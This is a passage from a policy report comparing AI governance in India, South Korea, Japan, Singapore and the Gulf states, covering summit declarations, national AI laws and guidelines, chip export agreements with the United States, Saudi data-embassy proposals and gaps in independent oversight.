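India presented this approach at the New Delhi summit. The day before the summit opened, the government's Press Information Bureau published a summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), in which it promised to keep AI from being concentrated "in a handful of firms or geographies" and linked the programme to India's strategic autonomy. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, had called the country's public systems "globally replicable" in his foreword to the guidelines.

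These texts do not accuse the United States or China by name. The World Bank was more direct in its *World Development Report 2026*, launched in New Delhi in October. It warned developing countries about depending on a few firms, mainly American and Chinese, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. India's offer has an advantage here, because a country that runs open-source identity software can keep using it even if India withdraws its help.

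### How independent is India itself?

India is much less independent in AI than in payments. The government subsidises chips that private companies install, so that researchers and start-ups can rent them cheaply. By February 2026 this scheme covered more than 38,000 chips, with a target of 100,000. But the chips come from abroad. Of the 18,693 chips that companies offered in the first round of bidding, 14,376 were two Nvidia models, according to Aryan's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*.

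American export law, including the November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, therefore applies to much of India's public compute. Membership of Pax Silica makes India's supplies more secure but ties it more closely to one of the two powers it wants to depend on less.

India's government is supporting four start-ups to build Indian AI models. It covers up to a quarter of their computing costs, partly in exchange for shares. These models may handle Indian languages better than foreign models do, but many Indian businesses still use American models, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models applied to Indians as well as other foreigners.

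Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, plans to announce a three-to-four-year roadmap for Indian-made chips. The chips are meant for inference, or running a finished model. India would still need foreign chips to train a leading model, which is harder. For now, India can fairly claim to offer other countries more control over their identity and payment systems, but not sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can use without another state's permission.

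### What did the BRICS summit in New Delhi agree on AI?

BRICS is a group of 11 large emerging economies, including Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and the UAE. India hosted its leaders on 12 and 13 September 2026. Their 140-point text and the February AI summit's declaration are both called the New Delhi Declaration, so they are easily confused.

The BRICS leaders wanted wider access to AI resources, as governments had in February. Unlike the February text, their text mentions safety and "mitigating potential risks", and it names deepfakes, disinformation and cybercrime among the misuses of digital technology (Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026)). The difference is modest, because their text contains no thresholds or testing requirements. Still, China, Russia, India and the UAE all accepted the word "risk", which suggests that India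 did not have to leave it out in February to serve developing countries' priorities.

The leaders also promised to implement an earlier statement on AI governance. In it, BRICS leaders called for global rules that respect sovereignty and operate within national regulation and the UN Charter, and for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", a phrase that suits both India's programme and China's.

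India won less support for its public digital systems. The leaders only "note" a proposal for a shared BRICS repository of digital public infrastructure and some pilot projects. Abrar (2026) reports in *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* that a proposed fund for start-ups is still only an idea. The declaration praises both India's AI summit and China's conference in Shanghai, so it does not favor either host's approach.

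### India reconsiders an AI law

Eight months after the summit, the Indian government changed its mind about legislation. In December 2025, Krishnan had said that no AI law was planned. But on 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He later said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" and that India should have a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. He wanted people to keep control of AI agents and be able to stop them.

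Krishnan said in October that "existential risks are laid out far more explicitly" than when the World Bank wrote its report. The report still advised countries to rely first on existing laws and voluntary standards, as India had in February.

The consultation paper missed its deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to recent developments in advanced models. NDTV Profit's *AI Law In The Works* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw has not decided whether India will pass a separate law or amend existing ones. He still expects industry to take primary responsibility for safety. Until the paper is published, other governments that want to copy India's approach cannot know whether "existing law first" was a lasting principle or a first stage.

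### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

The other three countries have settled on clearer positions, and two of them already have laws.

| Country | Main instrument | Penalties | Use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Guidelines and existing laws | None under the guidelines | Identity and payment systems in several countries |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | No clear case of a country copying it |
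| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025 | None | The Hiroshima Process, through the G7 and its partners |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools | None | A voluntary guide for Southeast Asia; companies in several countries |

**South Korea** passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after it hosted the Seoul summit. The law supports the AI industry but also regulates "high-impact" uses in areas such as health care, hiring and loans. Companies must manage the risks of these uses, provide human oversight and tell people when they are dealing with AI. They must also label AI-generated content.

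In South Korea, developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations have extra safety duties. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so it covers fewer models. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea whom the regulator can contact. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam's risk-based law came later, but it could just as easily have followed the EU's law as South Korea's.

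**Japan** gave priority to promoting AI. Its law of May 2025 created a headquarters under the prime minister to plan research, computing and the use of AI. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and advise the company responsible, but this law does not let them impose fines. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

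Japan has had more influence abroad through the Hiroshima Process, which it launched in May 2023 as chair of the G7. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 published 11 principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code calls for testing before and after release, protection against theft, and public reports on what a system can and cannot do. Unlike the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, it does not ask companies to set risk thresholds or stop if risks are too high.

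The OECD added a common questionnaire in February 2025, and about 20 organisations answered in the first round. It publishes their responses, which makes companies easier to compare, but it does not audit the answers. Japan had launched a wider "friends group" in May 2024, with 49 countries and regions that supported the process. Members endorsed its aims but did not have to write the code into their own laws.

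**Singapore** offers testing tools instead of a general AI law. AI Verify, launched in 2022 and released as open-source software a year later, lets a company test its own AI system for qualities such as fairness and robustness. For example, a bank could check whether its lending model rejects women more often than men with similar incomes. The bank would also answer questions about how it supervises the system. It would then receive a report that it can show to customers, though the report does not certify that the system is safe. A second tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models and applications built on them.

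ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, adopted a voluntary AI guide in 2024 that draws heavily on Singapore's framework. Singapore has also helped lead the joint tests run by the network of AI safety institutes. In April 2025, researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions agreed in Singapore on a list of safety priorities, which covered how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release. Singapore could host this discussion partly because it works closely with both the United States and China.

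### Who would enforce it?

Critics of India's governance model doubt that voluntary measures can handle serious harm. The government said in December 2025 that its guidelines did not allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI (Press Information Bureau (2025)). But nobody can be fined for breaking them, and the official summary two months later admitted that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability".

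AI agents make the problem harder. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI engineer, said in NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper* (2026) that stopping an agent requires revoking its access and cancelling its pending jobs, and does not undo what it has already done. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, India's current rules do not make clear whether the bank, the developer or someone else has to pay.

Defenders can reply that existing laws already carry penalties and that regulators know their own industries. This argument is convincing when a bank breaks financial rules, but it leaves the same gap for general-purpose models as in Britain. South Korea has closed part of that gap, though a $20,000 fine will hardly deter a large developer. Japan relies on companies to follow official advice, which may work better with Japanese firms that deal with the same ministries every year than with a developer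 in California.

### Civil liberties

India's shared systems could also make it easier for a government to watch or exclude people. If identity, welfare and payments all depend on one number, officials can connect records that used to be separate. Some poor Indians have been refused food rations because Aadhaar did not recognise their fingerprints. AI could repeat such mistakes on a larger scale. Sagar Vishnoi, another expert NDTV consulted, warned that systems used in welfare, credit and hiring could shut people out by caste, religion, tribe or gender.

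Supporters answer that people without any identity document are excluded too, often from everything at once. Consent tokens and limits on data sharing can reduce the danger. In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed Aadhaar for welfare but stopped private companies from demanding it. The ruling shows that protection depends on law as well as software, but India's data protection law leaves a large gap by letting the government exempt its own agencies.

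There is a similar dispute about free speech. In February 2026 India gave platforms three hours to remove AI-generated content after an order from a court or a competent authority (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). A short deadline helps the victim of a sexual deepfake, because copies spread within hours, but it also gives a platform almost no time to challenge an order against political satire. Requiring a court order would protect political content better than relying on an official's request, and other governments should decide whether to require one before they copy the rule.

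## What governance models do the Gulf states promote?

The six Gulf states have different governance models. The UAE has an AI minister, a short charter and powerful state-linked companies. Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI policy under one authority, which has begun to draft much stricter rules. Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman have smaller programmes. None of the six appears to have a general AI law in force. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares their national strategies and calls the common approach "soft regulation", meaning strategies and ethical principles instead of binding rules.

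### The UAE's charter and companies

The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, in 2017. In July 2024, his office published *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out 12 principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight. The charter "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks", but it contains no tests or penalties and names no body to handle complaints. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program could cite the principle on algorithmic bias, but would need a separate law to win compensation.

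Binding rules apply mainly to particular places and sectors. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial laws, requires companies that process personal data with autonomous systems to tell the people affected. Pinsent Masons' *Gulf governments take ‘business friendly’ approach to AI regulation* noted in 2024 that no wider AI law had followed. Dubai also licenses self-driving vehicles. For products that no law covers yet, the UAE uses regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test them under supervision while officials develop permanent rules.

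The government is more willing to support rules abroad. The *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), which guides the country's diplomats, backs international rules to hold countries accountable for AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". The United States, the UAE's main technology partner, has since rejected global governance of AI. The UAE also wants "checkpoints within AI tools" so that governments can verify that the tools meet ethical standards. These checkpoints could help safety inspectors, but security services could also use them to monitor users. The document does not explain how the government would prevent this, and it does not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities.

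The companies meant to carry out the UAE's AI policy include G42, the investment company MGX and the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, MGX and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. Holding all three posts makes it easy for him to turn a policy into a data centre quickly. In *Emirates of AI*, a favourable account published by the US Chamber of Commerce, Soliman (2026) argues that the country's strategy, money, talent and infrastructure reinforce each other.

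### Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), founded in 2019, has three agencies. One writes policy on government data, one runs the state's data infrastructure, and one promotes AI research and use. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a consultancy's guide for companies, describes the government's approach as "acceleration and control".

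Most of SDAIA's AI rules are still guidance. Its ethics principles cover fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and it has added guidelines on deepfakes and generative AI. Under the generative AI guidelines, government employees should keep restricted data out of the tools and have a person review every output. According to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, these texts are not binding unless another law makes them enforceable. The same is true of the risk framework released in July 2026, under which organisations score each risk by its likelihood and impact.

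Saudi Arabia's main law with penalties is the Personal Data Protection Law, which SDAIA enforces. It allows fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), doubled for repeat violations, according to the National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (2026). The law applies to an AI developer that trains a model on Saudi residents' medical records, but it does little about a model that helps someone attack a power station.

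A draft Responsible AI Policy, which SDAIA opened for comment in April 2026, would go much further. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026) summarises its main provisions:

- SDAIA would sort AI systems into four levels of risk and ban the release of those at the highest level, "critical".
- Developers of high-risk systems would have to submit safety reports and test results, and could not release a system until SDAIA accepted them.
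- SDAIA could suspend critical or high-risk systems and act against companies that did not comply.
- Large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors would have to comply first.

Saudi Arabia's proposed policy would require private AI companies to register and renew their registration each year. If the government adopts the policy in this form, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) will be able to hold back a dangerous system before release. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) describes a shift from principles to duties that companies will have to build into their products.

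The policy's status is uncertain. In September 2026 SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, told a UNESCO forum that Saudi Arabia was still working on a comprehensive AI framework, according to Arab News' *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*. Courts may also not enforce a policy against a private company unless a law supports it.

### Foreign data under foreign law

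Saudi Arabia's most original proposal is the draft Global AI Hub Law, which would allow "data embassies" (data centres on Saudi soil where another country's law governs the information). The draft describes three kinds of hub. Despite its name, it doesn't regulate AI systems. The communications regulator opened a consultation on it on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

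| Hub | Who would use or run it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign state, for its own data and services | The foreign state's |
| Extended | A private operator, under agreements that involve Saudi Arabia and the foreign state | The foreign state's |
| Virtual | A private provider that hosts its customers' data | A chosen foreign state's, with help from Saudi courts |

If Malta wanted to keep a copy of its tax records abroad in case of an earthquake or a cyberattack, it could sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and rent space in a private hub in Riyadh. Maltese law would then govern access to the records, so a Saudi official could not simply order the data centre to hand them over.

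Malta would still depend on Saudi goodwill. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains that the Saudi cabinet could end any arrangement on grounds of Saudi safety, national security or sovereignty, or if the two countries broke off diplomatic relations. Pinsent Masons adds that the law's protections would then continue for at least 120 days while Malta moved its data. A government could reduce the risk of spying by encrypting its records and keeping the keys at home, but this works better for stored backups than for an AI service that has to read the data.

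The Saudi government does not appear to have enacted the law. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January 2026 that it had not been enacted, and CMS still lists it as a draft. G42 is already offering a similar service from Abu Dhabi and presents it as a cheaper option for countries where energy and land are expensive.

Saudi Arabia is stricter with its own residents' data. In October 2026 SDAIA proposed that organisations covered by the data protection law store personal data inside the kingdom, although they could transfer it abroad under certain conditions (Akin's *Saudi Data And AI Authority Proposes Amendments To Implementing Regulations* (2026)). If other governments adopted the same rule, Saudi Arabia would find it harder to attract their data, unless they treated a data embassy in Riyadh as home territory.

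### Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

**Qatar** founded Qai, an AI infrastructure company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, in December 2025. Qatar's central bank is stricter than most Gulf regulators and requires the financial firms it licenses to get approval before launching a high-risk AI system.

**Kuwait** has concentrated on skills, and has a programme with Microsoft to train citizens in AI and cloud computing. **Oman** has tested AI in health, education, justice and government purchasing. Ghanem's *‘No longer a future concept’: Gulf states accelerate push for AI innovation* reports both governments' accounts of their programmes but gives no independent evidence of how well they work.

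**Bahrain** has come closest to a separate AI law. The Shura Council, its appointed upper chamber, unanimously approved a 38-article bill on the illegal use of AI and AI-made content, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain launches national AI policy*. The council's approval alone does not make a bill law. In July 2025 the government instead published a national policy on using AI and adopted the Gulf Cooperation Council's ethics manual.

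That manual is the closest thing to common Gulf guidance. It stresses human dignity, wellbeing, Islamic principles and national identity. The member states have also agreed on a framework for personal data privacy (Oman Observer's *GCC initiates steps for a joint action on economic reforms*). But the council has no equivalent of the European Commission, so each government decides how to apply the guidance.

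### Investment before regulation

All six governments want AI to help their economies depend less on oil and gas, and they use public money to speed this up. They are also trying to become large customers for AI. Saudi Arabia's draft AI-First Policy would have government bodies consider AI by default whenever they plan a service.

On a visit to Silicon Valley in September 2026, Saudi Arabia's communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, offered AI companies computing capacity, capital and customers, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). He said the kingdom was working with private companies on more than 14 gigawatts of capacity, and gave its partnership with xAI to deploy the chatbot Grok as an example. The planned 14 gigawatts is about 15 times the capacity of the largest AI data centre operating that month.

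This offer probably attracts companies and other governments more than any ethics charter does. It depends heavily on American permission to buy advanced chips.

### Declarations, forums and trade fairs

Saudi Arabia held its first Global AI Summit in 2020, three years before Bletchley. At the second, in September 2022, members of the Digital Cooperation Organization adopted the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration, which has seven pillars on spreading the benefits of AI while preventing harm. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* names 11 signatories, including Jordan, Morocco, Nigeria, Pakistan and Rwanda. Only three of the 11 were later invited to Bletchley, so the other eight could discuss AI at the Riyadh summit but not at the British one. Like the later summit texts, the declaration created no legal duties.

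The Digital Cooperation Organization, founded in 2020, is a permanent intergovernmental body based in Riyadh. Its 16 members work together on digital skills, trade and government services as well as AI. Kuwait held the presidency in 2025, Pakistan followed, and Saudi Arabia takes over in 2027. Five Gulf states are members, but the UAE is not, which suggests that it prefers to build its own network rather than work through a Saudi-led one.

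At the third Riyadh summit, in September 2024, SDAIA and the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization presented a charter on AI for Muslim countries. Saudi Arabia also signed an agreement with UNESCO on ICAIRE, an AI ethics research centre in Riyadh that now operates under UNESCO's auspices (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research*).

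The centre helped host UNESCO's ethics forum in Riyadh in September 2026, where ministers and officials from 60 countries met in private. The resulting statement supports human rights, cooperation with civil society and more help for developing countries. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the centre issued it, according to Okaz's *المملكة و«اليونسكو» و«آيكير» يدعون إلى تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), so it is not a declaration that the 60 governments signed.

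In February 2026 Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 46 countries linked to the OECD. Jawlah's *Saudi Arabia joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* notes that the country was the first Arab member. Entarabi's *Officially* (2026) lists the expected benefits as trust in Saudi regulation and more foreign investment, which are as much commercial as diplomatic.

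At Saudi Arabia's first meeting as a member of the Global Partnership on AI, in Paris that June, the representative of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) called for practical tools that allow for countries' different priorities and institutions. She also wanted AI systems to reflect more languages, including Arabic (HeadTopics' *السعودية تشارك في الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي للمرة الأولى كعضو* (2026)).

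Abu Dhabi relies more on trade fairs. The organisers of AI Everything Abu Dhabi, held on 6 and 7 October 2026, expected more than 400 companies and organisations from 60 countries, and concentrated on moving AI from trials into daily use (Rasheed (2026), in *AI race enters a new phase*). Doha has hosted Web Summit Qatar, a similar technology fair, since 2024. These events help governments meet suppliers and investors, but they don't produce rules. The UAE will host a more political event, the AI summit, in 2028.

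### Do flexible rules suit AI?

Gulf officials argue that detailed laws cannot keep up with AI. A study by the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual work a person can) found no specialised rules for it anywhere and called for flexible governance that can adapt as the technology changes, according to Almowaten's *السعودية تعزز ريادتها العالمية في حوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). SDAIA also reviewed proposals for an international agency to govern such systems, so it does not treat flexibility as a reason to avoid international cooperation.

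The EU's delay of its high-risk rules supports part of this argument, since SDAIA can revise a guideline without new legislation. But speed is a weaker reason to avoid laws in Saudi Arabia and the UAE than in the EU, because both countries make laws by decree, without needing an elected parliament's approval. They could pass a short, binding law on the most dangerous systems and amend it within months. The draft Responsible AI Policy suggests that SDAIA has started to see the limits of guidance.

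### Who oversees the authorities?

The most serious weakness is the lack of independent oversight. SDAIA promotes AI, regulates it, enforces the data protection law and builds data centres for the government. Ata's *Saudi Arabia to build world's largest government data centre* puts the cost of one of them, the Hexagon centre in Riyadh, at $2.7 billion. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both SDAIA and Humain, the state-owned AI company. If Humain released a dangerous system, SDAIA officials would have to suspend a product made by their own chairman's company.

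Supporters can reply that a single authority has more expertise and avoids the contradictory decisions that several regulators might make. Saudi Arabia's cybersecurity authority and its financial and medical regulators also supervise AI in their own fields. This addresses concerns about competence but not the conflict of interest. Outside auditors could help if they could publish their findings without SDAIA's permission.

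Surveillance makes this gap more dangerous. In October 2023, Gulf attorneys general approved an ethics document that promotes AI for analysing judicial and criminal databases, with stated aims that include fairness and accuracy (Zawya's *GCC attorneys general approve use of artificial intelligence ethics document*). AI tools could help a prosecutor find a missed link between two burglaries, but they could also connect a critic's phone, travel and bank records. A Saudi citizen who suspected this would have to complain to SDAIA, which runs the state's data infrastructure.

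Criticism from outside the government is risky. The UAE arrested Ahmed Mansoor, its best-known human-rights activist, in 2017, a year after researchers found that someone had tried to put spyware on his phone. It later sentenced him to ten years in prison for his online posts. Saudi courts have also imprisoned people for social media posts. SDAIA publishes many drafts for comment, and companies' lawyers can criticise them in detail, which helps find unclear definitions. But this can't replace journalists and campaigners who are free to ask whether the police should have a system at all.

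Labour gets little attention in these texts, and the UAE charter's 12 principles do not mention workers. Migrant workers build much of the region's infrastructure, including its data centres, and their right to stay usually depends on an employer. Saudi Arabia and the UAE do not allow independent trade unions. Gulf governments have made real reforms, such as banning outdoor work in the midday summer heat and making it easier to change jobs. They could extend their AI policies by requiring every company that builds a publicly funded data centre to report injuries and unpaid wages.

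### Has any other country copied these rules?

No country outside the Gulf has clearly copied a Gulf state's AI rules. Canada and Kazakhstan have appointed AI ministers since the UAE did, but either could have done so without its example. Bahrain's adoption of the Gulf ethics manual shows cooperation within the region. Members of the Digital Cooperation Organization signed the Riyadh declaration without promising to change their laws.

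The Gulf states have mostly borrowed governance ideas rather than exported them. CMS finds that SDAIA's ethics principles closely mirror those of the OECD, and the four risk levels in the draft Saudi policy resemble the EU's. Even data embassies began elsewhere, since Estonia and Monaco already keep data in Luxembourg under their own law. If a foreign government signed up for a Saudi or Emirati data embassy, that would be the first good evidence that part of the Gulf approach has spread, although the government would be buying a service rather than adopting the host's rules.

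## How does Gulf participation affect AI diplomacy between other states?

So far, the Gulf states have affected where other governments meet and whose chips they use more than what they agree on. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have endorsed most of the summit texts open to them, but neither is known to have settled a disagreement between the United States and China. Their influence comes mainly from money, energy and a bargain with the United States over AI chips, which gives them some influence there but also gives the United States a lot of influence in the Gulf.

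### What did each Gulf state endorse?

| State | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oman | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bahrain | No | No | No | No |
| Kuwait | No | No | No | No |
| Qatar | No | No | No | No |

Britain did not invite Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman or Qatar to Bletchley, so their absence is not evidence of their views. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists ministers from only two Gulf states, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

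The UAE is on the final list of signatories to the Paris AI Action Summit's statement, and on an earlier version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Saudi Arabia is on neither, although its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that its delegation in Paris included Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi Data and AI Authority. Its reasons for not signing remain unclear. The statement's references to human rights can't be the whole explanation, because Saudi Arabia had accepted similar ones at Bletchley.

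India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE among 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, one more than the total announced shortly after the summit.

### The UAE goes from guest to host

The UAE won the right to host a summit just over two years after signing a British text. Days before the Paris summit, it agreed to invest €30–50 billion in an AI campus in France, a large share of the €109 billion that France announced. A year later, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, led the delegation to New Delhi, according to Middle East AI News' *Gulf states head to India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

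WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported from New Delhi that the UAE would co-chair the 2027 Geneva summit and host the 2028 summit. The Swiss president had spoken only of working with the UAE, so the two governments may not yet agree on what the role involves. If the UAE co-chairs in Geneva, it will follow India in co-chairing one summit before hosting the next.

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, said his country's task was to bring nations together and create places to develop joint policies. The announcement promises safe and ethical AI, help for developing countries, transparency and accountability. It doesn't mention severe risks, model testing or any result the UAE wants by 2028.

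### Why other governments want them there

The UAE can pay for infrastructure that most summit hosts can only ask companies to build. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and billions in France. The Gulf also has cheap gas and plenty of sun, and its governments can approve a site quickly, while developers in Europe and the United States may wait years for a grid connection. Building there is also risky, since Iran attacked the UAE with drones and missiles in 2026.

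India has close ties to the Gulf. More than 9 million Indians live there and send home over $50 billion a year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Abu Dhabi's G42 also helped develop NANDA, a Hindi language model with 13 billion parameters. G42's help doesn't by itself give the UAE a say in Indian policy, even if an Indian ministry were to use such a model.

G42 and Microsoft announced a $1 billion plan in May 2024 that included a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. The UAE promised another $1 billion for AI projects across Africa at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. The value of these pledges depends on what the partners build, but they give African governments a reason to attend a summit in the UAE, one that a country without an investment fund could not offer.

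### The chip agreements with Washington

When Donald Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, American companies announced AI deals worth tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia was to send 18,000 GB300 chips to Saudi Arabia's Humain, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. The American and Emirati governments planned a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank (G42, 2025).

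The buyers still needed export licences. On 19 November 2025 the American government authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. This was a small start, since a 1-gigawatt cluster needs hundreds of thousands of such chips. The department said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance" and that it would keep checking whether the companies met its security and reporting requirements.

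The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "compute diplomacy". The Gulf states pay for it partly with investment. Al Otaiba's response to the approval, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), cites Emirati investment in American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals.

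Qatar and the UAE then joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The UAE's official delegation to the Pax Silica summit in June included G42, its subsidiary Core42 and MGX, according to Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The UAE also backed the summit's joint statement on AI opportunities. Membership does not include a chip quota, and Saudi Arabia got its November approval before either neighbour joined.

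### What do the conditions require on Chinese technology?

The Commerce Department's statement doesn't spell out the security requirements for G42 and Humain. Hawkins reported in Bloomberg's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the requirements. Public documents therefore don't show whether, for example, the conditions ban Chinese equipment from the same buildings as the chips.

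America's public export rules restrict who may receive advanced chips. The licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). If Core42 wanted to sell GB300 servers to the Dubai office of a Chinese company, it would need American permission even though the servers would never leave the UAE. The November 2026 limits on renting out chips extend the same principle to Chinese customers who use the servers remotely.

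G42 had begun to cut its Chinese ties before any of this. Its chief executive said in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its American partnerships, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later.

The known restrictions do not cover Chinese AI models. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Gulf developer can therefore run Chinese software on American chips. Washington still controls the chips, which are the hardest part to replace because very few companies can make advanced ones, while anyone can copy an open model.

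### What changed after the war with Iran?

On 10 July 2026 the United States eased its export controls on the UAE. It removed the country from two groups that face tighter controls, one for chemical and biological technology and one for missiles, and placed it in a group made up mostly of close allies. The UAE is the only country in that group that is outside the international export-control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. The group does not include Israel or Saudi Arabia.

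The Commerce Department cited trade, the UAE's promise to prevent the diversion of American technology, and the country's support in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips since the Biden administration. They tried again after the war began, citing the trade benefits India received after becoming a major American defence partner in 2016.

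Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reported that the UAE government and approved companies no longer needed licences for chips, some satellites and military equipment. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) warned against reading the change as a general exemption. For many goods, the rule widens access to licence exceptions, which let sellers export without applying for a licence only if the sale meets set conditions.

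For AI chips, a sale now works roughly like this:

1. The seller checks whether the Emirati buyer is on the American list of approved entities. G42, Core42 and several American companies with operations in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, are on it.
2. It checks what the buyer has approval for, because the rule lists separate permissions. One covers advanced computing and another covers a licence exception for strategic trade, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains.
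3. It screens the buyer and the intended use, and keeps records.
4. A company that isn't on the list can ask the Commerce Department to add it, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Until then it still needs a licence for advanced chips.

G42 is free to buy chips for at least nine months, until about April 2027, two months before the Geneva summit. The UAE may therefore be preparing to co-chair the summit while it asks Washington to extend its main AI company's chip supply. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that G42 also plans to become an American company with mostly American owners. This could make its access to chips more secure, but it would greatly weaken the UAE's claim to sovereign AI, since the country's main supplier would be foreign.

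### Did the Gulf states choose sides on WAICO?

Oman is the only Gulf state known to have signed the WAICO agreement, although the identity of one founder is still unclear. The UAE's state news agency, WAM, reported the signing, citing China's Xinhua, and gave no Emirati view.

The signature lists don't include states' reasons for joining or staying out, so the explanations here are inferences. The UAE and Saudi Arabia probably saw little benefit in joining a Chinese organisation while they were negotiating for American chips. Qatar's membership of Pax Silica suggests that it reasoned similarly. Oman had less American hardware at stake and a long tradition of keeping on good terms with rival powers. The absence of Bahrain and Kuwait shows very little, because they also endorsed none of the summit texts.

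Another, simpler explanation is that Gulf states do not need WAICO to work with China. Xi Jinping promised Chinese support for AI in developing countries over the next five years and named the Arab League, which includes all six Gulf states, among the beneficiaries. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China would also fund 5,000 AI research projects, training programmes and cooperation centres. A Saudi university could accept a Chinese research grant without Saudi Arabia joining WAICO.

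### Do the Gulf states bridge rival blocs?

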